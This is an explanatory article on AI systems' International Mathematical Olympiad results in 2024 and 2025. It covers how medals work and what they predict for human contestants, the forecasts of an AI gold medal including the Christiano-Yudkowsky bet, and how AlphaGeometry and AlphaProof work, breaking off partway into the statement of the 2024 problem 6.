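# Reading the International Mathematical Olympiad results of AI systems, 2024 and 2025

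## What the Olympiad tests and what a medal says about a person

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for secondary-school students and the most prestigious mathematics competition at that level. It began in Romania in 1959 with 52 contestants from seven countries. By 2025, according to the IMO's *Results* page, it had grown to 630 contestants from 110 countries. AI companies now also test their systems on it. In July 2024, two systems from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reached a score that would have earned a human contestant a silver medal. In July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google reached a score high enough for gold. AI systems receive no medals, so their results are more accurately called "silver-level" and "gold-level".

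Both results started arguments about how soon AI would do research mathematics and whether it could now reason in general. Many of those arguments relied on a comparison with people. A teenager who wins such a medal is very bright and may well become a mathematician, so what should one expect of a machine with the same score? Whether the comparison is valid depends on what the contest tests and why a medal is informative about a teenager.

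### Six problems in nine hours

The IMO's *Regulations* let each country send up to six students, who must be younger than about twenty and not yet at university. They work alone on two consecutive days, with four and a half hours each day to solve three problems. They may bring pens, rulers and compasses, but no books, calculators or phones. The countries propose the problems, which must be new, and a jury of team leaders chooses six from a secret shortlist.

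Each of the six problems calls for a proof and is marked in whole points from 0 to 7, so a perfect score is 42. Some problems also ask for a number or a formula, but a contestant who finds it without proving it is right gets at most one point, as Epoch AI (2025), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, noted shortly before the 2025 contest. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team and was a marker at both contests, describes the marking in *IMO 2024 and 2025* (Chen, 2025). Before seeing any scripts, the human markers for each problem try to solve it themselves, then write a scheme that sets the points for each kind of partial progress. After the marking, the leaders of each national team, who have read their own students' work, agree on the scores with the markers. On the problem Chen marked in 2024, most scripts got 0, 1 or 7. Partial credit is scarce on other problems too, so a total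 mostly reflects how many problems someone solved completely. A score of 28 usually means four solved problems, and 35 usually means five.

No fixed score earns a medal. The jury ranks the contestants and gives medals to about the top half, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3, so about one contestant in twelve gets gold. *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (Myers, 2026) describes how the jury has voted on the boundaries since 2015: members see how many medals each option would give, but not the scores that correspond to it.

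The gold cutoff therefore varies from year to year. It was a perfect 42 in 1987, 24 in 2021, 29 in 2024 and 35 in 2025. Ties also limit the jury's choice of cutoff. In 2025, as Chen noted, 45 contestants scored exactly 35, so the jury had to give gold to all of them or none. It chose all of them, which brought the total to 72 golds, more than 11% of the field.

DeepMind's 28 points in 2024 were one short of gold, though the same score would have earned gold in 2017 or 2021. The 35 points scored by AI systems in 2025 exactly met the gold cutoff, but would have earned silver in 1994 or 1995. The exams differed in difficulty, but the cutoffs reflect only how difficult they were for people. Epoch AI called medals a "fickle metric" for AI because people and machines find different problems hard, while only people's scores determine the cutoff.

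### Which problems are hard

The problems come from four subjects: algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics. Combinatorics is the mathematics of counting and arranging things, and at the Olympiad it often takes the form of a puzzle or a game. In the other three subjects, a well-trained student knows many standard theorems. *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)* (Chen, 2025) tabulates the main ones. The geometry entries range from simple angle-chasing through complex numbers to inversion and projective geometry, while the combinatorics column contains little more than graphs and one fact about averages.

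In a combinatorics problem from 2024, a snail called Turbo tries to cross a grid from the top row to the bottom. The grid has 2024 rows and 2023 columns. Every row except the first and last hides one monster, and no two monsters share a column. When Turbo hits a monster, it returns to the top and tries again, remembering what it has found. The contestant must find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees Turbo can get across. The question is easy to understand, but no standard theorem answers it, so the contestant has to come up with an idea on the spot. For this reason, Epoch AI treated hard combinatorics problems as the best place in the contest to look for creativity in an AI system, as opposed to competent use of learned technique.

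Chen's document also supplies the usual measure of difficulty, the MOHS rating, which goes up in steps of five. A problem rated 5 is the easiest that would suit the IMO, and 25 is the lowest rating at which members of the strongest teams might struggle. A problem rated 40 is too hard for any slot but the last of a day, and perhaps fewer than five contestants solve one rated 50 ("brutal"). The scale continues to 60, for problems unsuitable for an exam. Chen's ratings for 2024 come from that document, and those for 2025 come from Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025).

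| Problem | 2024 | MOHS | 2025 | MOHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | 5 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 |
| 2 | Number theory | 25 | Geometry | 20 |
| 3 | Combinatorics | 45 | Number theory | 25 |
| 4 | Geometry | 10 | Number theory | 15 |
| 5 | Combinatorics | 35 | Algebra | 15 |
| 6 | Algebra | 40 | Combinatorics | 50 |

The 2025 column shows why that year's cutoff was high. A strong contestant could solve five of the problems, but almost nobody could solve the sixth, so many contestants finished on 35.

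Chen insists that these ratings are one person's opinions, and they concern well-trained human students. Two of the conventions matter when the contestant is a machine. The first is that tedious details count towards the rating, so a problem that yields to a long routine calculation can still rate as hard. Tedium may not hinder a computer, which can sometimes solve such a problem by brute force, meaning long calculation or case-checking without a new idea. The second concerns time. The third problem of 2017 had an average score of 0.042 out of 7, one of the lowest in the contest's history. Chen rates it only 40, because the problem before it had taken up everyone's morning, and many students who get it on its own solve it. A low human score can therefore reflect a lack of time. Even experienced people judge difficulty badly. In *MOHS was a mistake*, Chen (2024) complains of Olympiad students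 who confidently bet that 75% of contestants solved some problem and turn out to be far off.

### Proofs for people and proofs for software

Contestants write natural-language proofs, which are arguments in ordinary mathematical prose that a person has to read and grade. Writing one is a hard-to-verify task because no program can mark it right or wrong with certainty. A formal proof spells out every step in a programming language, usually Lean, so that software can check all of it. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explains that a Lean user applies small programs called tactics, each of which moves the proof forward a step, and Lean's core then verifies that the result is a valid proof.

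A proof checker like Lean is very convenient for reinforcement learning, in which a system makes attempts and its developers' software adjusts it towards whatever earned a reward. Lean can check millions of attempts automatically, but it can't check proofs written in prose, so for those developers need another way to tell good attempts from bad.

Test-time compute is the computation a system uses to answer a question, as opposed to the computation used to train it. More of it usually helps. When Hubert and colleagues increased the chip time for AlphaProof, one of the two DeepMind systems of 2024, from two minutes per problem to twelve hours, the share of past Olympiad problems it could prove rose by more than ten percentage points. A reasoning model is a language model trained to use test-time compute effectively by working through a problem at length before answering.

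### Why people trust the medal

By Epoch AI's count, at least a third of the winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, had won an IMO medal in their youth. Two of the four 2026 winners, Yu Deng and Jacob Tsimerman, had won IMO gold as teenagers (IMO, 2026).

Lists of successful medalists leave out the medalists who did not go on to notable careers. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) instead traced all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000, with or without a medal, through databases of doctorates and publications. About 22% had earned a doctorate in mathematics. With country and year held constant, each extra point at the Olympiad was associated with a one-percentage-point higher chance of a mathematics doctorate, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. It was also associated with a 0.03-percentage-point higher chance of a Fields Medal,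 a sizable increase given that only 0.2% of the sample won one. Points on the hard problems predicted later achievement better than points on the easy ones.

They found that gold medalists who went on to earn a mathematics doctorate were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as people with doctorates from the top ten mathematics departments. The gap is striking because the second group is already highly selected. But the comparison rests on few cases. There were 145 such gold medalists, and the whole sample included about nine Fields medalists (0.2% of 4,710).

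A broader follow-up, *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024), found a similar pattern when it matched Olympiad records against the winners of 126 scientific prizes. About one IMO gold medalist in 56 had won such a prize, compared with roughly one silver medalist in 150 and one in 862 graduates of Caltech, the most successful of the ten leading universities in the study. Gold is therefore a very strong signal of later scientific success, but about 55 in 56 gold medalists had won none of these prizes. Marcus (2025), writing with the computer scientist Ernest Davis in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, observes less formally that many top mathematicians did well in these contests, many did not, and plenty of top scorers became competent mathematicians and no more.

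The medal predicts somewhat more than one might expect, given how different research is from the contest. Agarwal and Gaule list the differences. Contestants know that every Olympiad problem has a solution, and they have only hours to find it, working alone and without a library. Researchers have years and colleagues, but they must also form concepts and decide which hypotheses are worth pursuing, which contestants never have to do.

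A person's IMO medal is some evidence of abilities the Olympiad doesn't test, partly because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even those with quite different content. This tendency, called the general ability factor, typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the differences between people on any given test. An employer who hears that an applicant won an IMO medal will assume that the applicant can also write a sensible report and learn a new job quickly, and will usually be right. This inference relies on a pattern in human test scores. Whether the scores of AI systems show a similar pattern has to be measured separately.

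### From a medal to a prediction

An example with invented numbers shows how to estimate the chance that a gold medalist will become a leading researcher. Suppose that 1 in 100 of 10,000 strong mathematics students will become leading researchers, which makes 100 future leaders and 9,900 others. Suppose also that 40% of the future leaders win a gold medal and 2% of the others do, so a medal is 20 times as likely among the future leaders. Then 40 future leaders and 198 others hold gold medals. If we know nothing else about a gold medalist, the chance that they will become a leading researcher is 40 out of 238, or about 17%.

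Odds give the same result with less arithmetic. The odds start at 1 to 99, and the medal multiplies them by 20, which gives 20 to 99, or about 17%. The factor of 20 measures how strong the medal is as evidence. If gold were equally common in both groups, the factor would be 1 and the chance would stay at 1%. A factor of 2 would raise the chance to about 2%, and a factor of 200 would raise it to 67%.

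Estimating a real factor would require counting how many leading researchers won gold, and how many comparable students won gold and did something else. Agarwal and Gaule's data are of this kind, but their figure of fifty compares the later success of two groups, so it is not such a factor. The factor of 20 in the example stands for a measurement on human beings, who grew up, went to school and practised for the contest in more or less the usual way.

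Even among humans, the significance of a score depends on who earned it. Agarwal and Gaule found that contestants from low-income countries went on to publish 34% fewer mathematics papers and receive 56% fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with the same Olympiad score. The gap may reflect differences in universities, money, or how hard the students had trained specifically for the contest.

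A machine differs from all of these people far more than they differ from each other. Hubert and colleagues report that AlphaProof practised on about 80 million formal problems, far more than any student could attempt. If systems get their scores from that sort of practice, high scores might be nearly as common among systems that will never do research as among those that will, and the factor would be close to 1. But whatever lets a machine solve Olympiad problems might carry over to research more directly than it does in a student, who may choose a career in finance instead, and then the factor would be above 20. We can't tell from the human records which is right. The starting figure of 1 in 100 also describes students, so it may not apply to machines either. To estimate a factor for machines, somebody would have to track what systems with and without high contest scores go on to do.

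## 2021 to 2023: forecasts of an AI gold medal and what it would mean

People began to forecast an AI gold medal in 2021, when no AI system had come near one, so they had no trend to extrapolate. Most predicted only when it would happen. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who competed at the IMO in 2008, also wrote down in advance how much a gold would change his mind about the future of AI, so both the date and the meaning he gave it can be checked.

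### The IMO Grand Challenge

Forecasts of an AI gold medal usually started from the definition in *IMO Grand Challenge*, a proposal by a committee of researchers for a contest in Lean. Someone translates each problem into Lean, and the AI must answer with a formal proof that Lean can check within ten minutes, about as long as a human marker spends on a script. The AI gets the same time as a student and no internet access, but may use any amount of computing hardware. There is no partial credit. The developers must release the system as open source before the first day of the IMO, in a form that others can easily run.

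Without partial credit, every score is a multiple of seven, so a system would have needed five complete solutions to reach the 2024 cutoff of 29. The open-source condition turned out to matter a lot because the companies with the best systems kept them private, though it has nothing to do with mathematical ability. The committee called its rules preliminary, and most forecasters kept some of them and dropped others.

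### Christiano and Yudkowsky

In November 2021 Christiano was debating the future of AI with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that advanced AI could destroy humanity. They disagreed about how suddenly AI would transform the world, and they looked for a bet that would be settled before it did. An AI gold medal by 2025 was one of the few candidates they found.

Christiano first gave an AI less than a 4% chance of winning gold by 2025. Then he looked at past exams and found that he had underestimated how often four solved problems are enough for gold. For each of the ten contests from 2011 to 2020, he considered whether a very impressive theorem prover (a program that searches for formal proofs) could win gold. He thought it was unlikely in four of those years and tough but possible in another four, and he could imagine the prover managing it in 2011 and 2015. He raised his forecast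 to 8%.

Yudkowsky gave a probability of at least 16% and said he would have to look into the question before going higher. He also disliked the open-source condition, because it could make the prediction fail even if the technology existed. Christiano published both forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (February 2022), treating Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16% after emailing him. The stake was credibility, and both of them thought gold by 2025 was unlikely.

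Christiano made a separate prediction about the hardest problem of each contest, giving an AI less than a 4% chance of solving it in any year from 2022 to 2025. To avoid later disputes, he defined the hardest problem as problem 6, unless problem 6 was geometry, or problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In those cases, he used problem 3 instead. Under this rule, the hardest problem was problem 3 in 2024 and problem 6 in 2025, both combinatorics.

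### Gold without the hardest problem

In his post, Christiano estimated that an AI was only twice as likely to win gold as to solve one specific problem. Readers found this strange, but they disagreed about which of the two probabilities was wrong.

One reader, who had recently served on the jury of the Romanian Master of Mathematics, a contest reputed to be harder than the IMO, thought gold was the much easier target. Juries accept problems that can be solved by brute force if that would take a good student more than a few hours, but a program can do the same work very quickly. Most geometry problems can be turned into systems of equations for a solver. In a year with two geometry problems, solving both this way would earn 14 points. An easy combinatorics problem and a manageable one from algebra or number theory would bring the total to 28, which is sometimes enough for gold.

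The reader's best example was the 2015 exam. Its five easiest problems were two geometry problems that could be solved by calculation, an equation to solve in whole numbers, an equation whose unknown is a function, and an easy combinatorics problem. A machine with specialised tools for each type might score 35 and still be far from able to solve the sixth, a hard combinatorics problem.

Another reader argued the reverse, that the hardest problem might be the easier bet. The jury picks problems that are hard for people, and some of those are trivial for software. Problem 3 of 2005, for example, was an inequality in three variables that a program can prove in one line by rewriting the expression as a sum of squares, which can't be negative. Christiano conceded much of this. He put the chance of such an inequality being the hardest problem at 2 to 3% a year, or about 10% over four contests.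 If one did appear, he gave a serious effort a 50% chance of solving it. That comes to 5%, more than the 4% he had given for the whole prediction. He kept the 4% anyway, and accepted that he should lose credit if an AI solved the hardest problem that way.

He agreed with the first reader that gold might depend on luck, since Problems 1 and 4 are often nearly mechanical and an AI would have four chances to get an easy exam. He believed that the hardest problems, especially those that need an idea invented on the spot, would be very hard for machines. Among people, he wrote, solving such problems is "pretty well-correlated with getting golds", but the correlation looked noisy for machines, so he had to raise his probability of gold a lot.

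The weakness in the comparison with a teenager is that an AI could win a gold medal without solving the hard problems. Christiano had noticed this more than three years before the gold-level scores. Agarwal and Gaule found that points on the hard problems were the better predictor of a contestant's later career. A student with a gold medal has usually shown some ability on those problems, or at least has the talent that goes with it.

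### What Christiano said gold would imply

Christiano nevertheless thought an early gold would be fairly significant evidence. It would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040, meaning AI that changes the world on roughly the scale of the industrial revolution, from 25% to perhaps 40%. It would also raise his probability of a fast takeoff, in which AI advances quickly from about human ability to far beyond it, from 30% to perhaps 50%. He gave the second increase because gold would suggest that progress depends more on engineering effort and on what people choose to work on than on the steady growth of models.

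Converting his probabilities to odds, as in the previous section, shows how strong he considered the evidence. A probability of 25% is odds of 1 to 3, and 40% is odds of 2 to 3, so gold would double the odds of transformative AI by 2040. He therefore considered gold by 2025 twice as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2040 as if it doesn't. Since he gave gold an 8% chance overall, this implies a chance of about 13% in the first case and 6% in the second. For a fast takeoff, the odds start at 3 to 7 and become even, an increase by a factor of about 2.3.

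A factor of 2 is modest, and it applies only to gold by 2025. Christiano presumably expected an AI to win gold at some point, so a gold in 2035 would have changed his view little. His update depended on gold coming early, and somebody who already expected it by 2025 had no reason to make the same update. Because he thought gold by 2025 was unlikely, its absence would have lowered his 25% only to a little under 24%.

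He put the chance of a bronze or silver at very roughly 20% and said that result would not change his view at all. Gold without the hardest problems would change it in the same direction as gold with them, but somewhat less. He also called the bet mostly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in. In his view, it offered little evidence about whether AI progress is smooth, because few people had been investing in theorem proving, and a neglected field can advance suddenly when somebody makes an effort.

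### Scoring the bet

Christiano measured the stakes in bits, a standard way to compare forecasters. The score is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two forecasters gave to what actually happened. Yudkowsky had given gold a 16% chance and Christiano 8%, a ratio of 2, so Yudkowsky would gain one bit if it happened. If it did not, Christiano would gain about 0.13 bits, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky 84%, a ratio of about 1.1.

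The stakes were lopsided because both men thought an AI gold medal was unlikely, so the absence of one would do little to show whose forecast was better. Each man expected to gain from the bet. Christiano saw a 92% chance of winning an eighth of a bit and an 8% chance of losing a whole bit, for an average gain of 0.04 bits. By his own probabilities, Yudkowsky would gain 0.05 bits on average.

One bit means that someone who trusted Yudkowsky and Christiano equally beforehand should now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. Christiano included this in the post, then moved it to a footnote after a reader objected that the update was far too large for a question neither of them had studied closely. The objection was reasonable, since another commenter who put gold at 30% and said it was "just an intuition" would have finished nearly two bits ahead of Christiano.

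### How the bet resolved

Before the 2025 contest, Christiano explained when he would concede, on the page of *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a question on the play-money prediction site Manifold. He required a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July 2025 had solved enough of that year's problems to reach the gold cutoff, without partial credit and within four and a half hours a day. The developers could not adjust the system after seeing the problems, or make a hundred attempts and report the best. He would accept natural-language proofs, and a company's own grading if it looked defensible, and he did not require the system to be open source.

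In July 2025 OpenAI and Google each announced complete solutions to five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. The Manifold question resolved to "yes" with Christiano's confirmation, which meant that Yudkowsky had won.

Neither company's model solved problem 6, so Christiano's other prediction held. (DeepMind's systems had not solved problem 3 in 2024 either.) The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), judged the result "not super clear cut" because Christiano's doubts had largely been about the hardest problem. The gold itself leaves little room for argument, but by Christiano's own terms it calls for the smaller update, somewhere short of 40% and 50%. Mowshowitz also remarked that by 2025 many people already put the chance of transformative AI by 2040 far above 40%.

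Christiano was less right about how a machine would win gold. He recalled on the Manifold page that his main worry in 2021 had been a more traditional theorem prover getting lucky in a year when the cutoff was 28 or lower. He thought such a prover could solve enough problems for gold in 10 to 20% of years. Instead, language models did it by writing proofs in prose, in a year when the cutoff was 35. They also had some luck with the exam, since the only problem with a MOHS rating above 25 was the one they missed.

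He thought his first guess had been so low because people tend to overestimate the difficulty of tasks in their own field. He thought he had then stayed too close to that number because he wanted to be consistent. But he attributed only part of the error to bias, since public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

### The same event under other terms

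People who forecast an AI gold medal under stricter rules have lost or are still waiting. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), Eric Wieser wrote two days after Christiano's side of the bet began to look lost that nobody seemed to be claiming the Grand Challenge, given its open-source condition. The models hadn't used Lean, either. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* tracks a real-money market that would pay out on "yes" only if a winner was declared for the Grand Challenge or a separate prize for open models. In late trades, a "yes" share that could pay a dollar cost a tenth of a cent.

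The same condition complicates the best-known series of forecasts. Mowshowitz quotes a summary of how the median predicted date for an AI gold medal moved from year to year:

| Forecast made in | Median year for gold | Years still to wait | Years later than 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | 2043 | 22 | 18 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 7 | 4 |
| July 2023 | 2028 | 5 | 3 |
| July 2024 | 2026 | 2 | 1 |

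The summary does not name its source, but the figures appear to come from Metaculus, a forecasting site where anyone can enter a prediction. The Metaculus question, *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), opened in March 2021 and does not count private systems. It was still open in September 2025, two months after the gold-level scores, with an estimated date of August 2026.

So the last column of the table is a little unfair to the forecasters, who were predicting something harder than what OpenAI and Google did. But the open-source condition probably doesn't explain much of the 2021 figure. Waiting for an open-source copy might add a year or two to a forecast, and the median was 18 years out. Most of the correction came between July 2021 and July 2022, well before any system had a medal-level score. Some people made bolder forecasts than the median. Mikhail Samin, an AI safety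 advocate quoted by Mowshowitz, bet in 2023 that gold by 2027 was more than 70% likely.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, put the question to a more carefully chosen group. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran until October 2022 and had 169 participants. Some were superforecasters, people who had done well in earlier forecasting contests, and the others were experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They forecast in stages and had incentives to be accurate and to persuade one another.

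According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters gave only 2.3% to gold by July 2025, the date it happened, and the domain experts gave 8.6%. The experts were thus almost level with Christiano, and the superforecasters were well below. Both groups had also underestimated AI on three other tests, but by less:

| What AI achieved by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
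|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems with short answers) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| IMO gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The figures are the probabilities each group gave to the results that AI systems reached. The experts did better on all four, but across the 38 questions that had resolved by then, which also covered weapons and climate technology, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Extrapolating the current trend was more accurate than most individuals in both groups.

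The tournament's question about the date of a gold medal was separate from its questions about artificial general intelligence, so nobody had to say what a gold medal would imply about general intelligence. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, and the experts gave 9%. The experts came closer on the gold medal, but the institute found practically no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and how much long-term risk they saw. Accuracy so far therefore doesn't favour either camp on the risks.

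### Alexander Wei's forecast

One of the forecasts that missed by the widest margin was about the MATH benchmark, a set of high-school competition problems that are much easier than the Olympiad's and require only a final answer, not a proof. In 2021, when the best models solved about 7% of the problems, Alexander Wei's doctoral adviser, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, asked Wei to predict how well AI would do by July 2025. A panel of forecasters expected 52%, which startled Steinhardt. Wei predicted 30% and thought everyone else was too optimistic.

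OpenAI's o1 model reached about 95% on MATH in September 2024. Wei estimates that a top human needs about a minute for a MATH problem and about 100 minutes for an IMO problem, so a forecaster who expected 30% on MATH was probably not thinking about IMO gold. Wei, who led the OpenAI team that achieved a gold-level score, recalled the prediction in the July 2025 thread announcing that result, which Mowshowitz quotes.

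## 2024: AlphaGeometry, AlphaProof and the silver-level score

In January 2024 Google DeepMind published AlphaGeometry, the first AI system to approach medal level on Olympiad problems, though it could do only geometry. That July the company tried a successor, AlphaGeometry 2, on the new IMO problems, together with AlphaProof, a system for the other subjects. Both combine a language model that suggests steps with conventional software that checks them. Unlike chatbots, both need each problem in a formal language.

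### AlphaGeometry

AlphaGeometry consists of a rule engine and a language model that take turns, as Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*. The engine starts from the facts in the problem and applies if-then rules about points, lines and circles, along with algebra on angles, ratios and lengths. It adds the new facts to the known ones and repeats the process until it reaches the statement it has to prove or the rules yield nothing more.

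If the rules yield nothing more, the language model adds something to the diagram. For example, the task might be to prove that the angles at B and C are equal in a triangle ABC whose sides AB and AC are equally long. The engine can't prove this from the triangle alone, so the language model proposes a new point D, the midpoint of BC. This creates two smaller triangles, ABD and ACD, with matching sides. The engine can then conclude that they are congruent and that the angles at B and C are equal. Harder problems take more rounds, and the third problem of the 2015 Olympiad took three extra points.

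Extra points had been an obstacle for geometry programs since 1959, because there are infinitely many to choose from and most are useless. Earlier programs relied on rules of thumb written by people. AlphaGeometry's model learned from computer-generated examples instead. The developers generated nearly a billion random sets of starting conditions and ran the engine on each. For every fact the engine deduced, they traced back which conditions the proof had used. Sometimes the proof depended on a point that doesn't appear in the fact itself, just as the midpoint D helps to prove something about A, B and C. Anyone solving that problem from scratch would have to add the point, so the model learned from these cases which points to add. The procedure produced more than 100 million different theorems, about 9 million of them with extra points.

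Trinh and colleagues tested the system on 30 IMO geometry problems from 2000 onwards that its formal language could express. It solved 25. The average gold medalist would have solved 25.9, counting partial marks as fractions of a problem. The engine alone solved 14, so the language model seemed to account for the other 11.

Later experiments suggested that AlphaGeometry's language model contributed less than it had seemed to. Trinh and colleagues had reported only 10 solved problems for Wu's method, a classical technique that turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, combined it with AlphaGeometry's rule engine and solved 21 without any language model. *HAGeo*, the system in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025), solved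 25 problems with points added at random, as many as AlphaGeometry. With simple rules for choosing the points, it solved 28.

| Method | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, a general language model of the time | 0 |
| Wu's method, as first tested | 10 |
| AlphaGeometry's rule engine alone | 14 |
| Rule engine with human rules of thumb for extra points | 18 |
| Rule engine with Wu's method | 21 |
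| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| HAGeo with random points | 25 |
| Average gold medalist | 25.9 |
| HAGeo with simple rules for extra points | 28 |

The comparison between AlphaGeometry and the random-point system isn't exact, because the two use different engines. Still, it suggests that fast checking matters far more than good ideas in solving Olympiad geometry problems. The reader who told Christiano in 2022 that a program could solve most geometry problems by calculation was nearly right.

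### AlphaGeometry 2

The formal language of the first AlphaGeometry could express only 66% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. In *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025), Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues raised this to 88% by adding moving points and linear equations between angles or lengths. The 2024 problem involves such an equation, so the first version couldn't have attempted it. They also rewrote the engine, which cut its average running time on 25 hard problems from nearly 20 minutes to under 4 seconds. The new language models were trained on about 300 million synthetic theorems, and several searches ran in parallel and shared the facts they proved.

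The developers turned all the geometry problems of those 25 years into a set of 50, splitting some in two. AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of them, compared with 27 for the first version and 40.9 for the average gold medalist. Six of the eight it failed still couldn't be expressed in its formal language. Much of the success came from trying many suggestions from the language model. On the 26 problems that needed points added to the diagram, the system solved 2 using only the model's most likely suggestion and 9 using 32 varied suggestions. The others took a full search.

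Chervonyi and colleagues report that their geometry experts and IMO medalists saw "superhuman creativity" in many of the solutions. In *AlphaGeometry2* (2025), Marcus and Davis objected to both words. The later success of random points supports them, since it shows that a fast search can find a surprising construction without any insight. They also pointed out that AlphaGeometry 2 can't express many kinds of geometry problem that a bright high-school student solves easily. We could safely assume that a student who could solve 42 of these 50 problems could also solve the easy ones, but that assumption is false for AlphaGeometry 2.

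The specialised design was not essential either. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that by December 2025 a language model working with a geometry engine had solved 44 of the 50 problems after training on only 13,000 examples.

### AlphaProof

AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean. Google DeepMind used it for algebra, number theory and combinatorics, but not for geometry, because Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, lacked many of the concepts needed to state Olympiad geometry problems. Hubert and colleagues published AlphaProof's design in *Nature* in November 2025, sixteen months after the contest.

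Reinforcement learning needs a large supply of problems, and people had translated very few into Lean. The developers therefore trained a version of Gemini, Google's general language model, to do the translation. It translated about a million problems from ordinary prose, each in many different ways, to produce the 80 million formal problems on which AlphaProof practised. Many translations were wrong. In a test on 50 representative IMO problems, the final translator got 60% right at the first attempt. AlphaProof could still practise on a mistranslated problem, because it could try to prove or disprove the statement and Lean could check the result either way.

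AlphaProof is built around a neural network with 3 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The network first trained on code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 individual proof steps from Mathlib. Given an unfinished proof, it outputs a list of steps to try next and an estimate of how many steps remain. A tree search uses both outputs to try a step, lets Lean work out what remains to be proved, and continues from the most promising position, much as DeepMind's earlier program AlphaZero searched through moves in chess and Go. When a step splits the goal into several parts, the search gives priority to the part that looks hardest, because every part needs a proof.

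During the main training, AlphaProof picked a problem, chose at random whether to prove or disprove it, and searched until it succeeded or ran out of its allotted computation. The network then trained on the steps of the successful attempts. Each step carried a one-point penalty, which favoured short proofs. The system more often picked problems it had not tried much or could solve only some of the time, and it used more computation on those it repeatedly failed to solve.

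Hubert and colleagues report that the translation took about 100,000 TPU-days and the main training about 80,000. A TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day, so a single chip would have needed almost 500 years for both.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof kept training after it was given the question. Gemini generated hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results. AlphaProof then trained on these and on the original until it found a proof. On 258 past IMO problems outside geometry, twelve hours of search on one chip solved 43.7%. Training on variants raised this to 53.9% with 50 TPU-days per problem and to 58.3% with 500.

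### The July 2024 result

The developers froze AlphaProof before the organisers released the 2024 problems. Lean experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the problems, marked the solutions by the official rules. Both are former IMO gold medalists. They gave full marks for problems 1, 2, 4 and 6, for a total of 28 points out of 42, one below the gold cutoff. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), 58 of the 609 contestants reached gold.

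The next table compares these results with the contestants', which come mostly from Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025).

| Problem | Subject | Contestants who solved it | Google DeepMind's systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | Most | Solved in 2–3 days |
| 2 | Number theory | About a third | Solved in 2–3 days |
| 3 | Combinatorics | Very few | Not solved |
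| 4 | Geometry | Most | Solved in 19 seconds |
| 5 | Combinatorics | About a third | Not solved |
| 6 | Algebra | Five | Solved in 2–3 days |

AlphaGeometry 2 solved problem 4 by adding one point, E, which creates a right angle and several pairs of similar triangles. AlphaProof was much slower, taking two to three days on each of the three problems it solved, even with many chips running at once. Those solutions would not have counted under the time limit that Christiano later set for his bet. Epoch AI thought the delay mattered little, because engineers can usually speed up a method once it works. That is reasonable for judging what machines can do at all, but the silver-level score is generous as a comparison with the students.

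Having the problems translated by hand was a smaller advantage for AlphaProof than it sounds. In a side experiment, DeepMind's automatic translator correctly translated problems 1, 2 and 6, the three that AlphaProof solved.

Problem 6 asks for a number as well as a proof, and the number appears in the Lean statement that DeepMind published. A commenter in *AI achieves silver medal standard*, a LessWrong discussion, took this to mean that AlphaProof had known the answer in advance. Hubert and colleagues explain that Gemini proposed 500 candidates for each problem that asked for an answer, and that the right one was always among them. AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each candidate. This eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to problem 1 and 98% of those to problem 2, but only 7% of those to problem 6.

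### Problem 6

Problem 6 is about functions that turn rational numbers (fractions and whole numbers) into rational numbers. It calls a function f "aquaesulian", after the Roman name of Bath, the host city, if at least one of these two equations holds for every x and y:

- f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y
- f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y)

For each rational number r, S(r) is the sum f(r) + f(−r). The contestant must show that the number of different values S can take has a limit that holds for every aquaesulian function, and find the smallest such limit.

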